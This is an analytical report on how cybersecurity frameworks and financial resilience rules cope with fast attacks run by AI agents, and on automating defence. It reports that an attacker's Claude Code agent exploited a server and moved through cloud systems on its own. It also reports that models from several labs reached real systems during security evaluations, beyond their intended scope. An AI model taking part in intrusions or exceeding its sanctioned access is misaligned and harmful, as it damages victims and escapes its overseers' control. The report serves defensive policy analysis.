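| Protect networks from unauthorised access | 1 | Add layers such as multi-factor authentication and "zero trust", which means checking requests even from inside the network |
| Find the cause of an incident | 1 | Look for signs that the attacker used AI |
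| Contain incidents | 2 | Block or isolate systems so that the attack can't spread |
| Keep and test backups | 3 | Nothing specific to AI |

The first entry comes closest to a new time requirement. Megas and colleagues write that AI-enabled attacks require "a faster identification and resolution time than previous cybersecurity policy". They don't suggest how much faster, so the furniture shop could cut its deadline from 30 days to 29 and claim to have followed the advice.

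The draft is similarly vague about incident response. It calls for "more rapid" coordination with outside companies and suggests automated blocking of affected systems, but gives no time for either. For many other outcomes, it notes only that standard practices apply.

Some of the draft's priorities are hard to defend. It ranks containing an attack below finding out whether the attacker used AI, but if an attack can finish in hours, containment matters more during those hours. Megas and colleagues call the rankings subjective and say they are based on expert opinion and observations from the field. An organisation with limited time would be wise to put containment first.

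NIST also released the draft in December 2025, four months before the most relevant evidence, AISI's report of the first complete AI attack on a simulated company network. The draft describes attacks by AI agents as a growing threat, which was reasonable then, but many organisations have since had to deal with them.

### Priorities without requirements

The Cyber AI Profile adds priorities and advice, but no requirements, to NIST's framework. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) describes the profile as a set of recommended considerations, voluntary for most organisations. The law firm adds that customers, investors and regulators tend to think better of organisations that follow NIST's guidance.

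That reputation could eventually give the profile some legal force. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warns that it could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators and for people who sue after a breach. A plaintiff might ask why a company kept its 30-day deadline after NIST had advised faster repairs. But the company could reply that NIST never specified a period. Including one would make the advice much more useful in court and to security teams.

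The profile is also a long way from final. The December 2025 text is a "preliminary" draft, and NIST planned to release an initial public draft in 2026, before the final version. Comments closed on 30 January, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May to collect technical input. In August the page for *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the profile as a draft. As of early December, NIST does not appear to have released the public draft.

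The most visible change to the profile so far is in its name, where "SI" has replaced "AI". The government adopted the new term through an executive order in September, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

NIST could make the final profile more useful by publishing example deadlines for a few kinds of system, such as an internet-facing firewall, a staff laptop and a hospital scanner, and explaining the evidence for each. Organisations could still choose other deadlines, but they would have a starting point and would need to explain choosing a much longer one.

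### Gap analyses about a different kind of speed

Several published analyses claim to find gaps in these standards, and one of the gaps appears to concern speed. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) rates five frameworks on how well they cover ten causes of failure. On "speed asymmetry", NIST's framework, ISO 27001 and COBIT (a framework for managing IT) all get the lowest rating, "None".

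In the study, speed asymmetry is the gap between the minutes an employee needs to start using a new AI tool and the years a government department may need to write rules for it. The term is not evidence that the frameworks ignore fast attacks. As a remedy, Salahuddin and colleagues propose a continuous inventory of AI use and faster policy reviews. These measures could help stop civil servants from pasting secret documents into a chatbot, but they wouldn't speed up firewall patching.

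The ratings also rest on the researchers' own reading of the frameworks, as they acknowledge, not on tests or interviews. Some of the study's references to framework items are wrong. The study cites GV.OC-04 as part of NIST's separate framework for AI risks, but GV.OC-04 is a Cybersecurity Framework item about services that outsiders depend on. It also cites RS.MA-04 as a measure on suppliers, but that item covers the escalation of incidents. These mistakes don't show that the ratings are wrong, but they are a reason to check the ratings before relying on them.

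Two of the study's other categories are more relevant to fast attacks. The study finds that none of the five frameworks addresses "alert fatigue", where staff miss real threats among false alarms, and that only NIST's framework partly addresses teams that are too small for their workload. It cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which 66% of security teams could not keep up with their alerts. A company can meet a requirement to monitor its network and still have nobody free to read an important alert. This problem will probably get worse if AI leads to many more attempted attacks.

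The Hacker News article is weaker evidence, and it mostly concerns attacks on AI systems. It says the organisations in its examples had passed audits and met their compliance requirements, but it doesn't name the audits or cite any results.

### Analyses that do address attack speed

The bodies that set deadlines have done more useful work on attack speed. ASD extended its 48-hour deadline based on an average time to exploit, which it did not publish, while CISA weighed attack data against what agencies could manage. NIST's draft relies on published research, workshops and expert judgement, which may be why it gives a direction but no number.

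FedRAMP concluded that monthly scans are not enough for federal cloud services. That conclusion applies most directly to PCI DSS, which requires scans only every three months. There is little obvious reason to scan a website that takes card payments so much less often, particularly when software can do most of the scanning.

Attackers used about 200 of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's half-year data within 31 days of publication. By a rough estimate, a company that always took the full month PCI DSS allows for patching would have patched before the first known attack in about 60% of cases.

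With a shorter deadline, companies could have patched at most another 84 flaws, or 17% of the total, before the first attack. The remaining 23% were already under attack by publication day, though faster patching would still have protected companies that attackers had not yet reached.

This test is approximate, because a flaw's publication date can differ from its patch date, and not all the flaws were critical or in software that handles card payments. But it suggests that a month is too long to wait to patch a sizeable minority of exploited flaws. The median time to fully fix flaws in CISA's catalogue was 43 days in 2025, so even PCI DSS's one-month deadline would have required many organisations to speed up.

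### Do the principles depend on the attacker?

Supporters of these standards argue that deadlines are only a small part of them. All three support principles such as least privilege (giving each person or program only the access it needs), separation between systems, and several layers of defence. An AI agent that gets into a web server can't read the payroll from there if the server has no access to it. NIST takes much the same view in its draft, which says the controls stay the same.

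This is right about some defences but not others, because AI lets an attacker try many more times. Suppose each phishing message has a 1% chance of fooling an employee. If the attacker sends 10, the chance that at least one works is about 10%. If the attacker sends 300, it is about 95%. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, which is too simple, since employees may warn each other. But a defence that relies on people noticing something will generally get weaker as attempts increase.

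A firewall rule that blocks a network connection stops the three-hundredth attempt as reliably as the first. PCI DSS's limit on password guesses works the same way and is stricter than the one in Cyber Essentials. A company must lock an account after no more than 10 failed attempts, normally for at least 30 minutes, which allows about 480 guesses a day, compared with 2,880 under Cyber Essentials. Such measures deserve more weight now than they did against human attackers, who soon ran out of patience.

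Network separation and limits on account access can still fail if the attacker finds a flaw in the firewall or a password for an account with more access. GPT-6.2 Astra got past the internal separation in Zero Energy every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. So the same principles apply whoever the attacker is, but how much protection a company gets from applying them depends on the attacker.

### What a certificate shows, and the case of SolarWinds

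A company can endorse these principles without carrying them out. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an auditor found the company's process for managing risks in working order, but not that its web server is unable to reach the payroll system.

Critics often cite SolarWinds, a US software company, as a firm that attackers breached while it held an ISO 27001 certificate. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian foreign intelligence were in its network by September 2019. They hid a back door in updates for Orion, its network management program, and SolarWinds unknowingly began sending these updates to customers in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. The security firm FireEye, an Orion customer, discovered the back door that December while investigating a break-in on its own network.

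The intruders were therefore inside for at least 15 months, long enough for a yearly audit to take place. But an ISO auditor checks records and procedures, and would not normally search a network for intruders. A certificate also covers only the parts of the business within its scope. If SolarWinds' certificate did not cover the systems that built Orion, it was no evidence of their security. Customers should check a certificate's scope before relying on it.

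SolarWinds had also told customers that it followed NIST's framework. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company in 2023, alleging that its public statements about security were misleading and that its own assessments had found serious weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the commission dropped the rest in 2025, so no court decided whether the claim about NIST was true. The dispute shows how hard it is to hold a company to a framework that specifies outcomes but lets the company measure whether it has achieved them.

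AI played no known part in the SolarWinds attack, which shows an assurance gap that existed long before frontier AI. The attack also doesn't support shorter patch deadlines, because customers who installed the update promptly got the back door sooner. Network separation worked better, because the back door had to contact the attackers over the internet before they could use it. CISA later found that customers whose firewalls blocked such connections from their Orion servers had stopped the back door from working.

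## Catalogues of attacker methods, and the proposal to automate defence

Unlike most security frameworks, which list what defenders should do, MITRE ATT&CK lists what attackers do. Security teams use it to decide what to watch for. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the catalogue leaves out what makes AI-run attacks most dangerous. A team that recognises such an attack still has to respond before it is over, and in July the NCSC proposed giving part of that work to AI agents.

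### How ATT&CK works

ATT&CK has two main levels, tactics and techniques. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Each technique has a number. For example, T1566 is phishing, and T1003 is copying login secrets out of a computer's operating system.

MITRE bases the entries on observed attacks, according to ExecutiveBiz's *MITRE Launches ATT&CK Advisory Council* (2026). An entry typically names groups that have used the technique and suggests ways to detect or prevent it. A new method therefore can't enter the catalogue until someone has noticed and described it, and MITRE usually publishes a new version only about every six months.

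Suppose a hospital worries about a criminal group that gets in by phishing, copies login secrets and uses them to log in to other computers. The hospital's security team can look up these three techniques in the catalogue, check that it has an alarm for each and imitate the attack to see whether the alarms go off. Analysts also use the catalogue to rank threats, and have traditionally considered a group that used many techniques more capable than one that used a few.

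MITRE reorganises the catalogue when it stops being useful. The "defense evasion" tactic had grown to more than 40 techniques, some for hiding from security software and others for switching it off. A security team has to spot odd behaviour in the first case and notice that the software has stopped reporting in the second. Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that MITRE decided to split the tactic in two because they need different responses, and Tidal Cyber (2026), which sells products based on the catalogue, confirms that the new version made the change.

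### What 832 banned accounts did

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used ATT&CK to study 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose activity Anthropic knew about in enough detail. They matched the behaviour described in Anthropic's summary of each account to the version of ATT&CK current at the time, which gave 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics.

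Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. The attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection count for up to 35 points, how much the model could help for up to 35, and the actual or possible damage for up to 30. The researchers add the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that a zero in one part doesn't make the whole score zero. Multiplication could give zero to a beginner with no bad intentions who accidentally produced a self-spreading exploit, although someone should clearly look at that case. The score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

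Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 560 accounts (67%) used it to write malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or going from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was nearly as good a sign of high risk. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

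Attackers' skill was a poor predictor of risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so it accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques they used was a similarly poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026).

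One attacker, behind a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, scored the maximum of 100. The attacker used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did, but had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary security-testing tools and let it run much of the operation. Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys from inside the network and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems, deciding for itself what to probe next. A person set the goals and directed the final download of the stolen data.

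Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. They use "orchestration" to mean how an attacker links many steps so that an AI agent can carry them out in sequence.

### Same techniques, different attack

Two intruders can use the same eight ATT&CK techniques at different speeds. One might type every command and take two weeks, while the other uses an AI agent that finishes in an afternoon and tries another route whenever something blocks it. An analyst who ranked threats only by the techniques used would rank the two equally, although defenders would have far less time to stop the second.

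The hospital's alarms would still work against both intruders, since each alarm detects one technique. All 13,873 of Anthropic's observations fitted existing ATT&CK entries, which suggests attackers with AI mostly do familiar things. This evidence is limited, though, because the researchers were looking for ATT&CK techniques and would not have counted behaviour without an ATT&CK number.

The conclusion about orchestration is also weaker than the finding about skill, because it rests heavily on the one spying campaign. Across all 832 accounts, the best sign of high risk was lateral movement, which ATT&CK already lists as a tactic. "High risk" here means a high score on Anthropic's own scale, and the study doesn't test whether attackers with high scores did more damage.

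The data has other limits. It covers only the Anthropic users whom the company caught, so it misses attackers who use other companies' models, as many ARTEX operators do. Anthropic wrote the summaries, and Claude graded the attackers' skill. The records cover only what people asked Claude to do, so the 54 would not include an attacker who moved through a network by hand. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in scores.

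They propose adding categories to ATT&CK that apply across its tactics and describe autonomous decisions and the chaining of steps. In June Anthropic said it was in talks with MITRE about this. MITRE's advisory council, which includes people from Microsoft, Google and CISA, could help settle the details.

Anthropic could read the attackers' instructions, but a victim sees only logs and network traffic, and it is hard to tell from those whether a person or an agent chose the next step. Speed is a useful clue, and CISA now advises organisations to watch for high-volume bursts of activity, according to Help Net Security. A category defined by something a victim can observe, such as the use of ten techniques in ten minutes, would probably help defenders more than one defined by the attacker's software.

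### Two hours from alarm to action

NIST's framework asks organisations to detect and contain attacks but sets no time limit for either. Much of the delay comes after the alarm is raised. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac of the software company Dariel says that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. Florian Roth estimated that deciding to switch off a business system would take another hour.

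The timeline below uses 45 minutes for the first task and 60 for the second. It also assumes that the alarm goes off one minute after the break-in and that an analyst is free 15 minutes later.

| Time since the break-in | People do every step | AI gathers the evidence | Company approved isolation in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm goes off | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Analyst opens the alert | 16 min | 16 min | After isolation |
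| Evidence is ready | 1 h 1 min | 21 min | After isolation |
| Manager approves | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 21 min | Before the attack |
| Computer is off the network | 2 h 2 min | 1 h 22 min | 2 min |

Even the slowest version would interrupt a three-hour intrusion with 58 minutes to spare, but only the last would be fast enough to stop a five-minute theft like the one Microsoft observed. In this example, AI that gathers evidence saves 40 minutes but doesn't shorten the hour spent waiting for approval. Slankamenac also warns that one person can still delay the response even if a company automates the whole investigation.

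Isolating a computer doesn't stop every attack. In that theft the agent got in with leaked secrets, so there may have been no infected laptop to disconnect, and the victim would have had to suspend the leaked key instead. Even doing that within two minutes might have been too slow, because the agent spent part of the five minutes finding the key.

Attacks too fast for people to respond to existed before frontier AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives the example of WannaCry, malicious software that spread between networks on its own in 2017 and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. WannaCry relied on one exploit, though, and Microsoft had released a patch for supported versions of Windows about two months earlier. Meeting a 14-day patching deadline protected a company from that exploit, but an AI agent that finds one flaw patched can look for another way in.

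Figures on how ready companies feel often come from firms that sell security products. Darktrace, which sells defences that use AI, surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals for its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). It found that 87% said they were seeing more AI-driven threats and that few felt ready to stop them. Respondents can't always tell whether an attacker used AI, so the 87% may partly reflect how much they have read about AI-driven attacks. A timed drill would be much better evidence of readiness.

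### Cyber Shield

NCSC, working with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced its plan for Cyber Shield on 7 July 2026. "Red" agents would search British networks for weaknesses, while "blue" agents would detect break-ins, contain them and fix problems automatically. NCSC's reason is that attackers with AI can already cut the search for targets and vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

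Futurescot lists six capabilities the system would need. Two, scanning the country's networks for exposed systems and blocking known malicious domains, involve few changes inside anyone's network. For another two, each organisation would control its own agents, but the agents would work together and share what they learn in real time. The last two are finding and fixing weaknesses faster than people can, and making AI reliable enough that owners will let it change live systems. These look hardest, because a mistake could stop a hospital's computers from working.

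Sharing information about attacks in real time could be especially valuable. The NCSC's public warning about autonomous attack tools came weeks after the first reports of attacks. If one hospital's agent could send the addresses an attack came from to agents at other hospitals, they might block it within minutes. That would help less against ARTEX users who keep changing their addresses, so the agents would also need to share how the attackers behave.

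Finding more weaknesses doesn't help unless someone fixes them. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked in Professional Security whether a large scanner's findings would lead to fixes or "simply disappear into the abyss". The British government's trial of AI for finding weaknesses had this problem on a small scale. According to *When AI leaves the lab*, its findings still had to go through the usual patching process, in which people set priorities and review the fixes.

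Red agents could also attack the wrong system. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The NCSC would therefore need very reliable limits on any agents that probe power companies and hospitals.

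The NCSC plans to test the technology with government and critical sectors before moving to commercial products, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) reported in May that the government hoped to have the system running within five years. Open-weight models may match Astra long before then, so British organisations may have to manage for several years without the shield.

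### Why defenders can't simply copy attackers

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why automated defence may lag behind automated attack. He starts from a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker's agent can usually tell whether an exploit worked. If it fails, the attacker has lost little and the agent can try again.

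Defenders often have no such clear signal, and they work on systems that people are using. Martin cites Chismon's examples of a patch that takes down the VPN and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. Someone has to weigh such risks and answer for the result. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence if either took down the company's IT, except that they can't phone an attacker to complain.

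NCSC's method is to judge each defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Roughly, a team asks how many systems the action touches, how much harm it could do, how important those systems are, how well the team can foresee the effect and how easily it can undo it. Applied to some common actions, the method might give results like these:

| Action | Reach | Harm if the action is wrong | How easy to undo |
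|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an alert for an analyst | No live systems | The analyst may be misled | Easy |
| Isolate one staff laptop | One computer | One person can't work | Easy |
| Suspend a key that programs use | Every program with that key | Services stop, perhaps including sales | Easy once someone finds the cause |
| Change a firewall rule | Possibly the whole company | Staff or customers lose access | Easy if the system logs changes |
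| Patch the VPN | Everyone who works remotely | Nobody can log in from home | Hard if the device won't restart |

The NCSC recommends automating the lowest-risk actions first, which often means advising a person instead of changing a system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. That is safe, but it saves only 40 minutes of the two hours in the timeline above.

A team can also make a risky action safer by learning more about its systems. If it knows every program that uses a key, it can predict what will stop when it suspends the key. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* argues that organisations without this kind of knowledge can't safely automate decisions at all. The ordinary record-keeping in a framework therefore helps determine how fast a company can respond.

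Chismon wants researchers to find ways to prove that an action is low-risk. For instance, AI might analyse traffic logs to show that a company knows every route its clients use to connect. An agent could then close the other routes without cutting anyone off. Chismon says this will take time, and that organisations should keep improving their security in the traditional way instead of waiting for it.

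### The case for approving containment in advance

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders* that attackers face constraints too, because they have to keep their agents from leaving evidence and a mistake could get them arrested. These risks restrain some criminals but seem to do little to restrain state hackers, or people as careless as the ARTEX operators who left their databases open to the internet. A better objection to Chismon's contrast is that attackers' agents also misread results, as some ARTEX agents did.

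Krell's practical proposal is more convincing. A company would approve a class of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, name an owner for each system and test that it can undo each action. Changes with wide or uncertain effects would still need a person's approval. IT-Online reports a similar proposal from Slankamenac, who adds that managers would have to accept mistakes in perhaps one or two per cent of automatic actions. Krell and Slankamenac both work for technology companies and may benefit if customers automate more.

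That error rate is easy to accept for laptops. Suppose a company with 500 staff automatically isolates 500 laptops a year, and 2% of the isolations are wrong. If each mistake interrupts one person's work for half an hour, the company loses five hours of work a year. It would lose 20,000 hours in an attack that stopped everyone from working for a 40-hour week. The same error rate could be unacceptable for a payment server, where one mistake on a busy Saturday might do more harm than a year of laptop mistakes.

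Attackers could also exploit automatic isolation by deliberately setting off alarms on hundreds of computers, so that the company disconnects itself. A limit of, say, ten automatic isolations an hour would prevent this, with a person deciding on any more. But a real attack might spread to more than ten computers, so the company would still need someone on call.

Human approval is also an imperfect safeguard. An approver woken at 3 a.m. who accepts every proposal adds a delay and very little protection. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a guide for security managers, warns that approvers tend to trust an AI's proposals too readily. It recommends that a second person recheck a sample of approved actions, and that an agent's permission to act alone expire unless the person responsible renews it.

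Both NCSC and its critics would automate low-risk actions and keep people in charge of the rest, so they are closer than their language suggests. Chismon's argument is strong for patches and firewall changes on important systems, but it is a poor reason to leave an infected laptop connected for two hours. Frameworks could require companies to write down which systems staff or software may disconnect without asking, and to practise disconnecting them outside office hours. An auditor could then check how long the last drill took from alarm to isolation, which would be better evidence of a "timely" response than a written policy.

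## Resilience rules for banks and insurers

Financial regulators in the EU, Australia and the UK expect some attacks on banks and insurers to succeed. Their rules require firms to keep intruders out, and to keep payments and other vital services running after a break-in or restore them before the disruption does too much harm. In principle, faster attacks should undermine these rules less than they undermine patch deadlines, because a bank has to rebuild a wrecked payment system however quickly the intruder got in.

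The EU's main resilience law for the financial sector is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to most financial companies since January 2025. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) sets security duties for banks, insurers and pension funds in its standard CPS 234, in force since 2019. In July 2025 it added CPS 230, on keeping critical operations running. Since March 2025, the UK's operational resilience rules have required firms to be able to keep disruption within set limits.

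### Duties with a time limit

The UK's reporting times below come from new rules described in Mondaq's *Operational Resilience*.

| Duty | EU (DORA) | Australia | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it | 72 hours after noticing it (CPS 234), or 24 hours if it disrupts a critical operation beyond the firm's limit (CPS 230) | From 18 March 2027, 24 hours after deciding that it is reportable, or 4 hours for payment firms |
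| Later reports | An update within 72 hours of the first report, and a final report within a month of the last update | No fixed time | For larger firms, a final report within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 at most |
| Longest disruption | Each firm sets its own limit, but clearing houses have 2 hours | Each firm sets its own limit (CPS 230) | Each firm sets its own limit |
| Test of recovery plans | Yearly | Yearly | Regularly |
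| Simulated attack | Every 3 years, for selected firms | No fixed interval | No fixed interval |

If a bank notices an intruder at 9 a.m. on Monday and classifies the incident as major at 3 p.m., DORA requires it to tell its supervisor by 7 p.m. that day. CPS 234 would give an Australian bank until 9 a.m. on Thursday. Even attacking one bank at a time, an attacker who needed three hours for each could break into three more before the DORA deadline and 24 more before the Australian one.

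These reports help supervisors understand the damage, but they are too slow to warn the next victim. DORA also lets banks share threat information directly with each other, which could be much faster, but doesn't require it.

CPS 234 has another reporting deadline suited to slower attackers. A firm that finds a serious weakness it can't fix promptly has 10 business days to tell APRA. The firm must deal with the weakness in the meantime, but APRA may hear about it long after an attacker could have used it.

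The limits on disruption are more flexible. In the UK, a firm identifies its important services and sets an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption that customers or markets could bear. A bank might decide that card payments can be down for 12 hours and mortgage applications for three days. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the most mature firms also consider the value and volume of what is affected. This makes sense because an hour without payments does more harm on payday than on a Sunday night.

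DORA's technical standards require firms to scan the systems behind their critical functions for vulnerabilities at least weekly, compared with every three months under PCI DSS. But DORA has no general deadline for installing fixes, so firms set their own, as they do under ISO 27001.

### What three years between tests assumes

In the test DORA requires every three years, hired attackers target a firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, imitating real criminals or state hackers. This is much closer to a real attack than a scan or an audit. But a bank that finished its test in December 2025 might not have another until December 2028. Models released at the end of 2025 completed about 34% of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company on average, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European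 Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. Within a year, two models could take over a much better protected network.

Even regulators' assessments can go out of date between tests. In July, the trade body UK Finance (2026) summarised a report in which the Bank of England took some reassurance from the lack of evidence that frontier models could reliably compromise well-defended targets. AISI's Zero Energy results weakened that reassurance less than five months later.

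DORA lets supervisors ask for tests more or less often than every three years, so they could respond to frontier AI without a change in the law. CPS 234 goes further by requiring firms to match how often they test their security to how fast vulnerabilities and threats change. This is probably the best wording in any of these rules for dealing with frontier AI, but each firm has to judge the rate of change for itself. APRA (2026) found gaps in firms' security testing against attackers who use AI, which suggests that some firms were judging that rate badly.

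More tests also take up the time of people who could be fixing flaws. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a banking lobby group, asked the European Central Bank (ECB) to delay simulated attacks under DORA so that specialists could work on repairs. A delay could make sense for a bank with a long list of known flaws, since a test might mostly confirm what it already knows, but it would be a mistake for a bank that has fixed its known flaws and needs to find the others.

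### What regulators did in 2026

Australian, UK and EU regulators published statements on frontier AI in 2026, but none of the statements changed a rule. In some, regulators mainly urged firms to move faster, while in others they reinterpreted existing rules.

In its April letter, APRA told firms to patch promptly and threatened enforcement against those that manage AI risks badly. It also found that firms' timetables for patching and fixing settings did not consistently match the faster threat, but said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". In May, the markets regulator, ASIC (2026), urged firms to act at once and consider the difficulties of patching daily, but stressed that its expectations were not new.

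A regulator doesn't need a rule about AI to act against a firm that neglects basic security. *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) cites ASIC's A$2.5 million enforcement outcome against FIIG Securities, an investment firm, for security failures under its general licence obligations.

UK authorities started in much the same way. In May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury asked firms to fix flaws and recover more quickly, and added that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. (The FCA is the UK's financial conduct regulator.)

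In November, UK regulators proposed guidance on how existing rules apply to cyber attacks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) reports that firms would have to use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework to develop and assess their defences. The regulators expect the guidance to prompt firms to review their defences and fix gaps.

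The ECB imposed the most concrete task. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, the chair of its supervisory board, Buch (2026), told the heads of the euro area's largest banks on 7 July that DORA's requirements remained "highly relevant and valid". Buch nevertheless gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan with measures, resources and timelines. To free up staff, the ECB postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk by five months and offered to consider other adjustments case by case.

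The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and markets, interpreted DORA in more detail. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) gives examples of suitable measures without adding requirements. It warns that annual penetration tests may no longer be enough. DORA requires critical systems to be tested at least once a year, so the ESAs think a bank could meet that minimum and still test too rarely. They have so far addressed this content gap only through advice.

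### One flaw, many victims

Banks often use the same software, cloud services and security products, so a flaw in one of them can expose many banks at once. AI makes it easier both to find such a flaw and to attack everyone who has it. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (ESRB, 2026) concludes that there is not yet a fully effective way to limit this risk. The board had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (ESRB, 2026).

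A recovery plan that works for one bank can fail when many banks need to recover at once. Suppose attackers use a flaw in a popular remote-access product to wreck systems at ten banks. Each bank has a contract with the same recovery company, which has three teams, and each team needs two days to restore a bank. A bank attacked alone would be running again in two days, but the last of the ten would take eight. All ten could have passed their yearly recovery tests, because each test assumed that the teams would be free.

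The ESAs similarly warn that recovery plans often assume only one of a firm's systems will fail at a time, and may not work if an attacker exploits flaws in several different systems at once.

Attacks through shared software happened before frontier AI. In 2023, criminals used a zero-day in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. CNA's *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years* reports that UK financial firms notified the FCA of 49 incidents that June. In October 2026, when autonomous attack tools were spreading, firms reported 38.

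DORA requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. It also puts the most important suppliers under direct EU oversight, and the ESAs named 19 of them in November 2025. This is more than most security frameworks offer, but the ESRB warns that the registers may miss dependencies further down the chain. A bank's register would include the company that runs its payroll, for instance, but perhaps not the free software library inside the payroll program. If someone found a flaw in the library, the bank might not know it was affected.

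A rushed patch can cause the same kind of disruption as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. If every bank installed an urgent patch without testing it, one bad patch could stop them all. Banks could reduce this risk by installing the patch on a few exposed systems first and waiting an hour or two before updating the rest.

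### Dependence on one AI provider

AI companies can be shared suppliers too. APRA found that some firms relied heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI, and that few had tested how they would replace a critical provider. An insurer might use the same model to sort claims, detect fraud and answer customers. If the model became unavailable, all three would stop together, and the insurer might need the same staff to do all three by hand. APRA therefore expects firms to have a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation.

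An AI provider can become unavailable without an attack. The ESRB reports that Anthropic suspended access to its latest models in mid-2026, citing US export controls. A bank that relied on those models for fraud checks would have needed a second model it had already tested, or enough staff to do the checks, because restoring its own computers would not have helped.

British authorities have begun to rehearse such failures. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes an industry exercise in October on the loss of a global cloud provider. Another, planned for December, will cover how authorities would handle several AI-related incidents at once. The Bank of England will also include frontier AI in its 2027 resilience stress test. These exercises should reveal more about shared suppliers than another round of tests at individual banks would.

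### Do resilience rules age better than patch deadlines?

Limits on how long a service can be disrupted probably remain valid when attacks are faster. If customers can manage without card payments for 12 hours, that stays true however quickly the attacker got in. A fast attack can also be easier to recover from. If an intruder broke in this morning, last night's backup should be clean, but one who has been inside for three months may have tampered with every recent copy. For that harder case, the UK's draft guidance expects firms to be able to rebuild critical systems without backups that may have been compromised, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*.

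A system restored from a recent backup still has the flaw that let the attacker in, and an AI agent can attack it again as soon as it is reconnected. The bank therefore has to patch the flaw or block access to it before bringing the system back online. If no patch exists, it may have to choose between reopening a vulnerable service and exceeding its limit on disruption.

Stopping an attack can also cause a bank to exceed its limit on disruption. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) warns that a bank may have to revoke the keys that its programs use, or take whole systems offline, to contain a fast attack. Suppose a bank has a 12-hour limit on disruption to payments, but its investigators need 20 hours to be sure that the intruder is gone. The bank must either reconnect while the intruder may still be inside or exceed the limit. A bank that has never rehearsed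 this choice would face it for the first time during an attack. In *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed*, a joint summary of industry meetings, APRA and ASIC treat this lack of preparation as a priority gap and want boards to settle questions about shutdown and recovery in advance.

Recovery can't undo data theft. The attacker who used ARTEX against South Korean banks would still have the stolen data even if the banks had restored every affected system within an hour. Recovery plans usually include a limit on data loss, but it covers how much recent data the firm could lose from its own systems, not how much a thief could copy. Preventing theft still depends on access controls, separation between systems and early detection. Detection is a particular concern. ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* reports that a 2025 review of the Bank of England's simulated attacks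 found it was a common weakness.

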